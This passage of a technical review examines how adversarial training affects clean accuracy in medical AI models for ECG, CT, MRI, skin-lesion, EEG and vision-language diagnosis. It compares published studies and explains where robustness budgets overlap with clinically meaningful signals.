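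More varied training images help somewhat. When the researchers also shifted and rotated the training digits, the hardened networks agreed with people more often, but networks trained with large budgets were still worse than the ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trained a network on both kinds of altered image, with people supplying the labels where the digit might have changed. The network became fairly robust to both errors, provided that the two kinds of training ran at the same time and not one after the other. The labeling would be expensive if radiologists had to do it.

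### Heart traces: a budget of 0.05 mV

Whether the conflict arises in medicine depends on how ε compares with the smallest change that alters a diagnosis. The electrocardiogram (ECG) is an unusually clear example because doctors use numerical thresholds to read it. The ST segment is the flatter stretch after each main spike of the trace, and if it is raised, a coronary artery may be blocked. For most leads, the usual threshold for emergency treatment is a rise of 0.1 mV (1 mm on standard ECG paper) in two neighbouring leads.

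In a simple example, two ECG traces are identical except that the ST segment lies at 0 mV in the normal one and at 0.1 mV in the abnormal one. An attacker can shift the voltage of each sample by up to ε.

| Budget ε | ST level an attacker can give the normal trace | ST level an attacker can give the abnormal trace | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 mV | −0.03 to 0.03 mV | 0.07 to 0.13 mV | Right on both, even under attack |
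| 0.05 mV | −0.05 to 0.05 mV | 0.05 to 0.15 mV | Right on both without an attack, robust on only one |
| 0.10 mV | −0.10 to 0.10 mV | 0 to 0.20 mV | If robust on one, wrong on the other even without an attack |

At 0.05 mV, the attacker can turn both patients' traces into the same trace. The model can give that trace only one answer, so under attack it gets one of the patients wrong. At 0.1 mV, the attacker can turn either trace into the other. A model that calls the normal trace normal, and keeps that answer for every change of up to 0.1 mV, therefore misses the heart attack even when nobody has altered the data. Both limits follow from how close the two traces are, so they apply to every model, however large its training set.

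Adversarial training tends to give up accuracy on the rarer group. Suppose 950 people have the normal trace, 50 have the abnormal one, and the budget is 0.1 mV. A model that calls everyone normal has an error of 5% under attack, and no model can do better. Adversarial training therefore favours this model, which has an overall accuracy of 95% but misses all 50 patients. Developers can give the abnormal cases more weight, but enough weight to reverse the outcome makes the model flag all 950 healthy people as abnormal.

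In real patients, the rise varies continuously rather than falling into two groups 0.1 mV apart. Patients with rises of 0.09 mV and 0.11 mV fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but a budget of 0.01 mV is enough to make them indistinguishable. Some conflict therefore remains at any budget ε above zero, and its size depends on how many patients lie within ε of the threshold.

The threshold is higher in the leads over the front of the heart, at 0.15 mV for women, 0.2 mV for men of 40 and over, and 0.25 mV for younger men. For a heart attack at the back of the heart, doctors look in the front leads for a drop of only 0.05 mV, so the two regions meet there at a budget of 0.025 mV. The official definition of a heart attack changed in August 2026, but Nedungadi (2026) mentions no change to these ECG thresholds in the summary *Top Things to Know*. Cardiologists increasingly regard the thresholds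 as a poor guide because some blocked arteries never produce enough ST elevation to meet them, and the signal that reveals the blockage in those patients may be even smaller.

A developer who chose units carelessly could easily set a budget this large. For example, scaling a 4 mV range to run from 0 to 1 and borrowing 8/255 from the image studies would give a budget of about 0.125 mV.

An ℓ∞ budget also does not distinguish between changes of the same size that differ in clinical meaning. Breathing can make the whole trace drift by 0.1 mV or more, which has no clinical meaning because doctors measure the ST segment against the nearby baseline. If only the ST segment rises by 0.1 mV, the patient may need emergency treatment. The model's output should change with the rise and not with the drift, but no single value of ε separates them.

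### Brain scans: 8/255 is about 2.5 Hounsfield units

Computed tomography (CT) measures density in Hounsfield units (HU), on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A screen cannot show the whole scale at once, so radiologists choose a window. A common one for the brain covers 80 units, from black at 0 to white at 80. If a model receives the scan in that window, a budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by

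8/255 × 80 ≈ 2.5 HU.

In the first hours of a stroke, the affected tissue takes up water and darkens slightly on CT. A commonly quoted rule of thumb is that each additional 1% of water lowers the density by 2 to 3 HU, which is about the size of the standard budget. An attacker could therefore erase this sign from a patient's scan or add it to a healthy person's, and changing each scan by half the budget, 4/255, would make the two identical. This comparison is rough because the darkening depends on the time since the stroke began and on how badly blood flow has fallen. Fresh bleeding is usually tens of HU brighter than the surrounding brain, so the same budget threatens its detection much less.

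The size of a perturbation in Hounsfield units (HU) depends on the CT window as much as on ε. An ε of 8/255 is 12.5 HU on a 400-unit abdominal window and 47 HU on a 1,500-unit lung window. If a paper reports only "8/255", readers can't tell how large a clinical change the model was trained to ignore.

This does not prove that a model trained at 8/255 misses early strokes. Random noise in a CT scan often exceeds 2.5 HU per pixel, and a radiologist still sees the stroke because thousands of neighbouring pixels darken together. A network could learn to detect this pattern while ignoring many other changes of equal size, but adversarial training does not encourage this because the pattern is itself among the permitted changes.

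### MRI reconstruction: too stable or too sensitive

Some medical networks produce the image itself. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records spatial frequencies, from which a computer calculates a picture. To make a scan four or eight times faster, the scanner skips most of the measurements and a network fills in the rest. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, write the scan as

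y = Ax + n,

where x is the true image, A the measuring process, n the noise and y the recorded data. Because of the skipped measurements, different images can give the same data. If some pattern z satisfies Az = 0, the data are identical with and without it. All such patterns together form the kernel of A. If a lesion lies entirely in the kernel, no method can recover it from the data. If it lies almost entirely there, it leaves a faint trace that a network may or may not pick up.

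When a lesion barely changes the measured data, a network that reconstructs the image cannot be both accurate and stable. Suppose a lesion changes the image by a distance of 1 but the data by only 0.01. If the network reconstructs the image to within 0.1, both with and without the lesion, its output must change by at least 0.8 when the data change by 0.01. That is an amplification of at least 80-fold, so noise of the same size as the lesion's effect on the data can make the lesion appear or vanish. If hardening limits the amplification to tenfold, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.1, although the true images differ by 1. The two errors must then add up to at least 0.9, so at least one reconstruction is off by 0.45 or more. It may show a real lesion at about half strength, or a faint lesion where there is none.

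*The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025) proves much more general results, which apply to any reconstruction method, not only neural networks. A method that performs too well on one image can transfer details from it to another image, where they are false. A method that performs too well on two or more images can invent details or become unstable. The paper also proves that these failures are not rare where they occur, and that standard training may encourage them. The theorems establish what can go wrong and why, but not how often lesions are missing from hospital scans as a result.

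Leaving a reconstruction network unhardened does not protect small findings, because ordinary networks are often too sensitive to small changes in their input. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) added noise to knee scan data and judged the resulting images with a senior radiologist. The noise was similar in level to the thermal noise in any scan, but chosen to do the most harm. In one patient with a mild ligament sprain, one network's image suggested an acute injury and another's suggested an old tear. Turning the patient's knee by less than five degrees also blurred a ligament in one example. These are selected examples from networks smaller than the originals, so they show that such errors happen, but not how common they are.

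Conventional hardening helps against such attacks but makes results on ordinary scans somewhat worse. In *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*, Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a network on knee scans. The training raised structural similarity, a score that equals 1 when two images are identical, from 0.44 to 0.82 under attack. On unaltered scans, it lowered the score from 0.944 to 0.896 and roughly doubled the squared error, from 0.0013 to 0.0027. Jia, Hong and colleagues did not report whether the lost detail included any lesions. Averages over a whole image are a poor guide to that, since a cartilage tear may occupy only a few dozen pixels.

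### Training a network to keep small features

Adversarial training can also push a network to preserve small findings. In *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020) used attacks to find small features that a network failed to reproduce, then trained it to reproduce them. They wanted networks to stop losing small abnormalities, such as tears in the knee's cartilage. A follow-up by Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, gives the details and tests the method on real lesions.

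The attack adds a small synthetic feature of ten connected pixels to a knee image. It tries 11 random shapes and positions and keeps the one that the network reconstructs worst. In symbols, the search is

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y + δ′) over all permitted features δ.

In this formula, x is the image from the reduced data, y is the image from the full data, and δ and δ′ are the same feature as it appears in each. The main difference from ordinary adversarial training is the δ′ term. Because the output image must contain the feature, the network learns to keep it, whereas an adversarially trained classifier learns to ignore a change because its answer must stay the same. The training loss also gives ten times the weight to errors in and around the feature.

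The researchers first checked that the skipped measurements had not erased the features. In more than 99% of cases, some information about the feature remained in the data, so the network could in principle have used it. They then trained two networks: U-Net, a standard design for medical images, and I-RIM, which had won an MRI reconstruction contest. To test the networks on real abnormalities, they had a radiologist mark the lesions in the scans, then used a separate classifier to look for them in small patches of the reconstructed images.

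| Network and speed-up | Synthetic features lost, before → after | Sensitivity for real lesions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4× | 88.9% → 3.4% | 69.9% → 70.7% |
| U-Net, 8× | 93.0% → 13.4% | 60.1% → 62.0% |
| I-RIM, 4× | 10.6% → 0.01% | 81.5% → 81.4% |
| I-RIM, 8× | 91.0% → 2.9% | 75.6% → 74.4% |

Training nearly eliminated the loss of synthetic features and barely changed general image quality, with the U-Net's structural similarity at fourfold acceleration going from 0.721 to 0.719. It helped little, if at all, with real lesions. The paper's reported 4.8% reduction in missed features seems to be the relative change in the U-Net's miss rate at eightfold acceleration, which fell from 39.9% to 38.0%. That difference was not statistically significant, and I-RIM became slightly worse. The classifier found 78.4% of the lesions in images made from the full data, so training recovered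 only about 2 of the 18 percentage points that the U-Net had lost.

The likely reason is that ten random pixels look little like a bone lesion. Calivá and colleagues also trained the networks to reproduce the lesions the radiologist had marked. The U-Net's sensitivity at eightfold speed then rose to 67.9%, a much larger gain, but the network still lost 93.0% of the synthetic features. I-RIM's sensitivity fell to 72.0%, perhaps because it had overfitted to the few real lesions available. Networks evidently learn to keep the kind of feature they are trained on, not small features in general.

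### What remains to be measured in patients

The real signals a hardened model loses therefore depend on which changes it is built to ignore. An ℓ∞ budget defines these changes by size alone, whether or not they are signs of disease, so the model can ignore a rise in the ST segment as readily as electrical noise if both are small enough. A defense that explicitly lists harmless changes, such as baseline drift, a turned knee or scanner noise, would be safer for patients but would protect against fewer attacks. Input filters involve the same choice, because they cannot distinguish lesions from the other faint patterns they remove.

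It is mathematically impossible for a diagnostic classifier to be both correct and robust when a permitted change to the input alters the diagnosis. The measurements of excessive invariance, however, come from handwritten digits. It is reasonable to infer that hardened classifiers miss early strokes or slight ST elevation, but none of the studies above tested this. An overall loss of clean accuracy in a medical classifier would not show it either, because the errors could be spread over all kinds of patients.

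Hardening did not make a model worse at finding small, faint objects in one medical-imaging experiment. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) used CT scans of a plastic block containing faint cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. Their network rates how confident a human observer would be of seeing a cylinder and marks its position. Adversarial training cut the success rate of a strong attack from about 50% to 7% for the confidence rating, or 13% when the training also covered the position. The network remained as good at finding the cylinders. But the cylinders had contrast levels of 45 and 55 HU, far above the few HU of an early stroke, and the background was uniform. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a finding is as faint as the perturbations.

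A fairly simple, direct test would compare a hardened model with an ordinary one of the same design, at the same false-alarm rate. Researchers could add realistic lesions of gradually increasing size and contrast to normal scans and record the smallest one each model detects. If the hardened model needs a larger or denser lesion, clinicians would learn far more from the difference in millimetres or Hounsfield units than from a percentage-point difference in accuracy.

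## What adversarial training has cost on medical images and on heart and brain signals

Adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy on most medical tasks where researchers have measured its effect. The reported losses range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, but the largest come from networks that evidently failed to train.

### Non-robust features in five kinds of medical image

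The most careful evidence on images comes from Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The datasets cover colon tissue under the microscope (PathMNIST), cross-sectional scans of the retina (OctMNIST), chest X-rays, CT slices of organs, and breast ultrasound. They shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels and trained a WideResNet on each dataset. They tried between 12 and 32 combinations of settings for each network, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

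Mouton's group tested whether medical images contain non-robust features by repeating the relabelling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues had run on photographs, changing each pixel by up to 4/255. A new network trained only on the altered, randomly relabelled images still reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on unaltered colon images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on unaltered chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Visible features may account for a little of this accuracy, as the group did not run the second version of the experiment, which would have ruled this out.

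They then adversarially trained a network on each dataset with TRADES, using ε = 4/255 and β = 5. Balanced accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% for colon tissue and from 82.90% to 72.60% for the retina. Across the five datasets, the drop ranged from about 2 to 12 percentage points. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from near zero to between 57% and 74%. Training with ε = 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further.

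Mouton and colleagues attribute the loss in clean accuracy to the missing non-robust features. That is plausible, but an adversarially trained network also needs more data than an ordinary one, and the experiments do not separate the two causes.

The researchers also tested the networks on copies of the images with blur, noise, altered contrast and heavy compression. The hardened network did better than the ordinary one on every dataset except the chest X-rays. It scored 45.78% on colon tissue, compared with 24.89%, and 60.90% on retinal scans, compared with 27.72%. The ordinary network's retinal score was barely better than guessing among four classes. By these figures, hardening would raise average accuracy if more than about 37% of colon images, or 24% of retinal scans, were as poor as the corrupted ones.

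Few clinics would accept images that bad so often. The corruptions were also artificial, and none of the test images came from a new hospital or scanner. The ordinary network saw no blurred or noisy images in training. Adding some takes much less computation than adversarial training and might have removed much of the difference.

### Does the choice of network matter?

Rodriguez and colleagues had found losses of similar size in 2022 with larger images (224 × 224 pixels). They hardened four versions of ResNet, a standard image network, ranging from 8 to 50 layers. The classifiers looked for pneumonia in X-rays, melanoma in skin images, and three eye conditions in retinal images. The table gives clean accuracy before and after hardening.

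| Network | Chest X-rays, ε = 3/255 | Skin lesions, ε = 1/255 | Retinal scans, ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% → 94.0% | 95.5% → 88.1% | 95.5% → 78.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% → 88.3% | 95.0% → 89.6% | 95.0% → 71.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% → 84.9% | 95.1% → 88.0% | 95.1% → 62.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% → 89.9% | 95.2% → 89.6% | 95.2% → 88.7% |

All four retinal baselines match the skin baselines to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error, so the true accuracy gaps on retinal images are uncertain. The figures for the adversarially trained models also appear to come from single training runs, while those for the ordinary models are averages of ten.

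Network size has no simple relationship to the loss of clean accuracy. The smallest network lost the least on X-rays, but the largest performed best on retinal images after adversarial training. More surprisingly, training against changes of at most one grey level lowered the skin classifiers' clean accuracy by 5.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

Rodriguez's group also tested a simple five-layer network without hardening it. It classified 96.4% of clean X-rays correctly, and 88.4% after a PGD attack of one grey level. The same attack reduced the ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.8%. The researchers therefore advise hospitals without security expertise to use the smallest network that is accurate enough. This does not reduce clean accuracy, but the attacks were very small. On the skin images, the largest change allowed in this comparison was a tenth of a grey level, which is too small to store in an ordinary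 image file because such files record only whole grey levels.

Network design seems to matter far more in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan, 2025). The researchers trained five networks on 2,637 photographs of skin lesions, with and without adversarial training at ε = 2/255, and tested them on 660 others. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 percentage points for ConvNeXt, a recent design that borrows ideas from transformers, and by 41.5 points for EfficientNet-B2, which is meant to save computation.

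The study does not list how many cancers each hardened network found, but the number can be calculated from the network's accuracy and F1 score. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.) The counts below assume that the 660 test images contained 300 malignant and 360 benign lesions, in the same proportions as the whole dataset.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Cancers found, of 300 | False alarms, of 360 |
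|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% → 82.3% | 279 → 262 | 60 → 79 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% → 70.2% | 245 → 109 | 43 → 6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.5% → 70.2% | 260 → 112 | 29 → 9 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% → 60.2% | 269 → 74 | 42 → 37 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% → 46.5% | 265 → 250 | 44 → 303 |

The last four hardened networks were too inaccurate for any clinic to use. Three missed most of the cancers, and the fourth, EfficientNet-B2, flagged almost everyone as having cancer. These results probably reflect failed training more than an accuracy loss that robustness requires. The hardened ResNet-50 was right on 60.2% of clean images but on 82.7% after a one-step attack, and DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B2 also scored higher under attack than on clean images. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

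One possible cause is batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal signals using averages gathered during training. If those averages come from attacked images, they may fit clean images badly. Batch normalisation is standard in the four networks that failed but not in ConvNeXt. The researchers also gave all five networks the same learning rate and trained each only once.

The ConvNeXt result is more credible. The model's AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.920, and it detected 17 fewer cancers and raised 19 more false alarms, which lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points. With only 660 test images, chance alone could shift that drop by about four points in either direction.

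### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, trained one such model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, to resist adversarial attacks, using about 71,000 pairs of an image and a multiple-choice question. There were eight types of image, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound. One version of the model answered directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

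| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary → hardened | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary → hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 95.4% → 92.8% | 26.1% → 82.3% |
| Reasoning first | 94.3% → 91.5% | 25.1% → 84.5% |

Losing less than three points on clean inputs while gaining more than 56 under attack is among the best trade-offs in the medical literature. The training method probably helped. In the first stage, only half of the batches contained attacked inputs, so the model kept training on clean ones. It also started from a general model already trained on a very large number of images.

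The attack may also have been mild. Pramana and colleagues used a budget of 0.01 and five PGD steps in training. They describe the attack as a change to the image, but in their settings they list it as a change to the "input embeddings", the numbers into which the model converts its input. A budget of 0.01 on those numbers has no fixed equivalent in grey levels. They acknowledge that they tested the models only with PGD and did not try attacks aimed at the reasoning. A stronger test might show less robustness for the same loss of clean accuracy.

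Ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial examples, seems to have made Qwen3-VL-4B easier to attack. Before any medical training, the model scored 78.0% on clean images and 59.5% under PGD attack. Fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy to about 95% but cut its accuracy under attack to about 26%. If a hospital adapts a general model to its own images and checks only clean accuracy, it could therefore make the model more vulnerable without noticing.

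### Heart signals and smooth attacks

PGD, an attack designed for images, makes an ECG look unnatural. It shifts each sample's voltage up or down separately, so neighbouring samples often move in opposite directions and the trace acquires small square steps. At 300 samples a second, these jumps occur over 3.3 milliseconds, and the heart does not produce such abrupt changes. A cardiologist might notice the steps, and a simple filter could remove many of them.

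In 2020, Han and colleagues introduced smooth adversarial perturbations to avoid this problem. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, give the formula:

x′ = x + average over m of (θ ∗ K_m).

Here x is the original trace and θ is a list of voltage changes, each at most ε in size. Each K_m is a bell-shaped set of weights, and ∗ replaces every change with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The attack uses five sets of weights, from 5 to 19 samples wide. Changes that alternate between +ε and −ε nearly cancel when averaged and hardly alter the trace, while holding θ at +ε for well over 19 samples (63 milliseconds) produces a smooth bump of full height. The attacker can therefore use only gradual changes, which look more like a real heartbeat.

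Smoothing barely weakened the attack on single-lead recordings from the PhysioNet 2017 challenge. Wiedeman and Wang's ordinary classifier, an ensemble that averages the outputs of three networks, scored 66.8% under PGD and 68.9% under a smooth attack with the same budget.

They hardened such ensembles on two datasets by giving each network two more hours of training on PGD-altered traces. On PhysioNet, where the task is to tell normal rhythm from atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise, clean accuracy fell only from 83.82% to 83.35%. On the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge (CPSC) dataset, which has 12-lead recordings and nine diagnostic classes, it fell from 80.28% to 58.37%.

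The benefits were just as unequal. On PhysioNet, hardening raised accuracy from 2.8% to 53.3% against attacks with five times the training budget. On CPSC, it raised accuracy from only 33.0% to 40.4%, even though the attacks stayed at the training budget. That 7-point gain came with a 22-point loss of accuracy on unattacked signals.

Wiedeman and Wang suggest that the networks were too small for the harder CPSC task. After padding, a CPSC recording contains 288,000 voltage values, 16 times as many as a PhysioNet recording, and the network had to separate nine classes instead of four. Too little training is another possible explanation. After about six hours of ordinary training, the networks for both datasets were trained for two more hours, although those with the larger CPSC inputs probably needed longer.

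A 22-point loss is not inevitable for 12-lead recordings. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (2024), Chen, Si and colleagues reached 84.9% clean accuracy on the same CPSC data with a hardened network of their own design. They trained it with a budget of 0.01, compared with Wiedeman and Wang's 0.025, on signals that both groups had scaled to run from −1 to 1. They also used eight leads instead of twelve and a test set with equal numbers of each diagnosis, so the two accuracies are only roughly comparable.

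The paper doesn't report that network's clean accuracy after normal training, so the amount lost to hardening is unknown. On a second dataset, MIT-BIH, the network scored 92.4% after hardening. Ordinary networks from other groups score 98% to 99% on that dataset, so hardening may have lowered accuracy by six or seven points.

The paper's main score makes the loss even harder to see because it multiplies clean accuracy by average accuracy under attack. A model with 95% clean and 60% robust accuracy scores 57%, the same as a model with 76% clean and 75% robust accuracy. The published score for MIT-BIH, 91.0%, does not fit this definition. Accuracy under PGD fell to 23% at the largest budget, and the product is between 60% and 70%, depending on how accuracy under attack is averaged.

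Training on smooth attacks alone may barely reduce performance on clean data. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, trained a network this way on PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection. Its F1 score on clean traces was 0.795, compared with 0.796 for an ordinary network, and both had an AUC of 0.919. Under a smooth attack, its F1 was 0.712, compared with 0.532 for the ordinary network. The loss on clean traces may be small partly because a network has fewer changes to withstand when all of them must be gradual. However, the study used the same kind of attack for training and testing, and it gives no results for ordinary PGD.

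Smooth attacks also look more like signs of real disease. A raised ST segment is a gradual change in the ECG trace, so a network that learns to ignore smooth perturbations could learn to ignore it too. An average F1 score would not reveal this failure if few patients in the test set had a raised ST segment.

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* takes realism further, for children with congenital heart disease.

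The method in that 2025 paper converts each trace into a compact code, alters the code and converts it back. The decoder has learned to produce only plausible heartbeats, so the altered trace looks natural, but it may look like the trace of a sicker heart. The attack therefore penalizes changes from the original trace, and the method's safety depends on whether that penalty keeps the diagnosis the same.

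### Brain signals

Most of the work on electroencephalograms (EEGs), scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity, concerns brain-computer interfaces, which let a person spell words or control a device by, for example, imagining a hand movement. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024) report in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* that earlier studies found ordinary adversarial training clearly lowers clean accuracy for these interfaces.

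They suspect that differences between people and between recording sessions are partly to blame, and correct for these before hardening the network. If X is one recording, with a row for each electrode, and R is the average of X·Xᵀ over a session, the corrected recording is

R^(−1/2) · X.

With a single electrode, this correction divides the signal by its typical size. Suppose the average power is 4 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday because the electrode sits better. The correction divides Monday's signal by 2 and Tuesday's by 3, the square roots of those powers, which makes the two comparable. With many electrodes, it also removes differences in how their signals vary together.

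Chen, Wang and Wu report that correcting the signals and then training adversarially raised both clean accuracy and robustness on five datasets and with three kinds of network. Correction alone is known to raise accuracy, so the fair baseline is a network trained on corrected signals without adversarial training. If the baseline used uncorrected signals, the gain from correction would be wrongly attributed to adversarial training.

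They set the budget as a multiple of the signal's standard deviation, an approach worth copying because it makes the budget roughly comparable across strong and weak recordings. The ECG studies above use budgets on different scales, so readers can't compare them without knowing how each group scaled its voltages.

More recent EEG work adds little evidence on how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) compares four networks under attack but leaves adversarial training to future research. It also reports almost 100% accuracy under attack for a network that scored 88.2% on clean data, which suggests the test was faulty.

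### Why the gaps differ so much

The table brings together the results that have a baseline. Figures are clean accuracy unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Data | Model | Training ε | Ordinary | Hardened | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Colon tissue | WideResNet | 4/255 | 88.6% (balanced) | 76.1% (balanced) | −12.5 |
| Mouton and colleagues | Retinal scans | WideResNet | 4/255 | 82.9% (balanced) | 72.6% (balanced) | −10.3 |
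| Rodriguez and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Four ResNets | 3/255 | 96.9–97.5% | 84.9–94.0% | −3.4 to −12.5 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Skin lesions | Four ResNets | 1/255 | 95.0–95.5% | 88.0–89.6% | −5.5 to −7.4 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Retinal scans | Four ResNets | 10/255 | 95.0–95.5% (doubtful) | 62.8–88.7% | −6.5 to −32.3 (doubtful) |
| Neethunath and colleagues | Skin lesions | ConvNeXt | 2/255 | 87.7% | 82.3% | −5.5 |
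| Neethunath and colleagues | Skin lesions | Four other networks | 2/255 | 85.2–89.5% | 46.5–70.2% | −15.0 to −41.5 (failed training likely) |
| Pramana and colleagues | Eight image types | Qwen3-VL-4B, direct answer | 0.01 | 95.4% | 92.8% | −2.7 |
| Pramana and colleagues | Eight image types | Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning first | 0.01 | 94.3% | 91.5% | −2.8 |
| Wiedeman and Wang | ECG, PhysioNet 2017 | Three-network ensemble | 10 (signal units) | 83.8% | 83.4% | −0.5 |
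| Wiedeman and Wang | ECG, CPSC 2018 | Three-network ensemble | 0.025 | 80.3% | 58.4% | −21.9 |
| Jia and Liao | ECG, PTB-XL | ResNet-18 | Smooth attack | 0.796 (F1) | 0.795 (F1) | −0.1 |

Excluding the doubtful rows, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on medical images by about 2 to 12 points. Losses on photographs are similar: Bunzel's *VanillaBench* found average gaps of about 8 points on two of the standard benchmarks. The ECG results are too few and vary too much to give a typical figure.

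A larger ε should reduce clean accuracy more, and it did when Mouton's group doubled ε. But ε explains little of the difference in accuracy loss between studies. Rodriguez's skin classifiers lost more clean accuracy at 1/255 than the smallest X-ray classifier did at 3/255. This may be because the diagnostic signs of melanoma are subtler than those of pneumonia, but differences in training could also explain it.

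The effect of a given ε depends on image resolution. In the weighted-sum example from the first section, an attacker's advantage over random noise grew with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 32 for Mouton's images and 224 for Rodriguez's, and clinical X-rays are often more than 2,000 pixels wide. Training a network to withstand 4/255 might therefore reduce clean accuracy more at full resolution. But shrinking an image to 32 × 32 pixels erases small lesions that a robust network could have used, so the loss at full resolution might instead be smaller. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends at higher resolution but have not tested this.

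Small datasets can widen the gap or narrow it, as described earlier. Having only 2,637 skin photographs to learn from may have contributed to the failed training.

Some of the variation in accuracy loss comes from how the studies compared networks. Mouton's group tuned the ordinary and adversarially trained networks in nearly the same way. Neethunath's group used one set of settings throughout, which can make adversarial training appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. The loss also depends on the measure, because adversarial training that mainly harms the detection of rare diseases lowers balanced accuracy more than overall accuracy.

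### Which patients bear the loss

Adversarial training affected the accuracy of Pramana's direct-answer model very unevenly across image types. Accuracy fell by about 7.0 points on CT, from roughly 96.6% to 89.6%, and by 4.8 points on retinal cross-sections, but rose by 1.6 points on photographs of the back of the eye. The published average loss of 2.7 points counts all eight image types equally. Weighted by the number of test questions, the loss is about 3.2 points, because CT and MRI supplied more than half of the questions.

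The version that reasons first also improved on photographs of the back of the eye and lost about five points on retinal cross-sections, but it lost 6.9 points on ultrasound, while the direct-answer version lost 2.5. Part of the pattern may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy more in some parts of an image than in others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RobMedNAS*, trained a network to turn MRI scans of the head into synthetic CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without a second scan. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when a tissue's outline in the synthetic scan matches the real one exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. After adversarial training, the score on clean scans stayed at 0.970 for the whole brain but fell from 0.786 to 0.775 for bone and from 0.921 to 0.908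 for soft tissue.

These losses are small, and the test set had only seven patients. Under attack, the score for bone rose from 0.539 to 0.742, a much larger change. Still, a report that gave only the whole-brain score would have shown no loss. The average error in brightness followed a different pattern, rising from 44 to 51 for the whole brain but falling from 41 to 37 for air.

None of the studies in the table breaks down the drop in clean performance by lesion size, age, sex, ethnicity or individual disease within a dataset. The skin study comes closest because its scores show how many cancers each network missed, but it does not report separate results for thin and thick melanomas or for light and dark skin.

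Balanced accuracy on PathMNIST is the mean of the network's accuracy on each of nine tissue types, so the 12.5-point loss could have arisen in very different ways. The hardened network may have become 12.5 points worse at recognising every type. Or it may have stopped recognising one type altogether, which would lower the mean by up to 11.1 points, and become slightly worse at the rest. One of the nine types is tumour tissue, so a pathologist would need to know which of these happened.

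The same question arises for the 22-point loss on CPSC. One of the nine classes is ST elevation, the sign described in section three as vulnerable to hardening. It is also among the rarest, with 185 of the 6,400 recordings that Chen, Si and colleagues used. A hardened network could miss all 185 and lose less than three points of overall accuracy. Researchers who have already trained such networks could answer the question without training new ones, by publishing the sensitivity for each diagnosis before and after hardening.

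## Training methods that keep more of the clean accuracy

The training method partly determines how much clean accuracy a hardened model loses. Researchers have tried to reduce the loss by separating clean and attacked images inside the network, limiting the size of the attacks, starting from an already trained model, adding data and combining two models. Most of these methods recover some clean accuracy, but several sacrifice robustness to do so, and some studies barely tested robustness.

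### Two sets of normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation, the rescaling step that may have spoiled some of the hardened skin-lesion networks, applies this formula to each internal signal h:

normalised signal = scale × (h − mean) / standard deviation + shift.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each signal, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a scale and shift that the network learns. The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images during training, and from stored averages afterwards. This works well when the images resemble each other, but attacks change the signals. Suppose a signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. An even mixture has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.66. A clean image with a signal of 3 should get a normalised value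 of 1, but it gets about 0.3 when the mixture's mean and standard deviation are used.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, avoided this with a method called AdvProp, which gives the network two sets of statistics, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. Each training step begins by attacking a clean batch using the auxiliary set. The program then runs the clean batch through the network with the main set and the attacked batch with the auxiliary set, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses. Both kinds of image share all the other layers. After training, the developers discard the auxiliary set and use the main one for every image.

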